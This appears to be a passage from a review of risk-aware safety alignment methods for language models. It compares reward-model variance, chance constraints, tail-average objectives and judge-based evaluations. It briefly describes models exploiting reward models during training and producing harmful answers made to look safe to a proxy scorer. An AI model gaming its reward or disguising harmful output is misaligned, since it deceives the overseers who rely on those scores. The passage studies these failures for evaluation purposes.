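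Even a scorer that nobody has exploited is imprecise about which outputs belong in the tail. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the models' scores for the same safety answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2.3. Part of this disagreement is harmless because some models score everything higher. The gap between a better and a worse answer varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Still, an answer that one model places in the worst 5% might fall outside another model's worst 5%. Banerjee and colleagues propose training that relies less on rewards with high variance across models.

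The chance constraint has a different weakness, because it monitors the probability of fixed safe answers rather than what the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab found evidence that the two can diverge, using a safer version of Qwen-3.5-4B aligned with a method called Antibody. Fine-tuning this model on film reviews raised its headline harm score from 0.204 to 0.378 with the chance constraint, but only to 0.273 with Antibody's own defence. On mathematics, the chance constraint had the lower score, at 0.347 compared with 0.519 for Antibody.

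They explain that the probabilities of the safe answers don't fully capture the extra safety from Antibody, and that they had not retuned the threshold $\tau$ for the new reference model. They propose scoring the model's own answers with a reward model in future work. That would bring the constraint closer to the model's real behaviour, but the model could learn to exploit the reward model during training.

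An outside judge can detect some of this exploitation. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. It judged RAD's tail-average version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The single-percentile version, which had the worst training cost, was judged less harmful in 39.6% and more harmful in 31.8%. The large differences in training cost are therefore a poor guide to which model another judge would prefer on new prompts.

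Liu and colleagues checked their results with Gemma 4 31B and got a ranking of methods similar to that from the training scores. They take this as evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one scorer. But they report win rates, which can be high even if the worst answers have not improved.

They also acknowledge that people should check the results, and suggest a test that matches the objective. Raters would score several answers to each prompt, and the researchers would average the worst human scores. The raters would have to see all the sampled answers, because if they saw only the ones with the worst proxy scores, they would miss harmful answers that the model had learned to make look safe.
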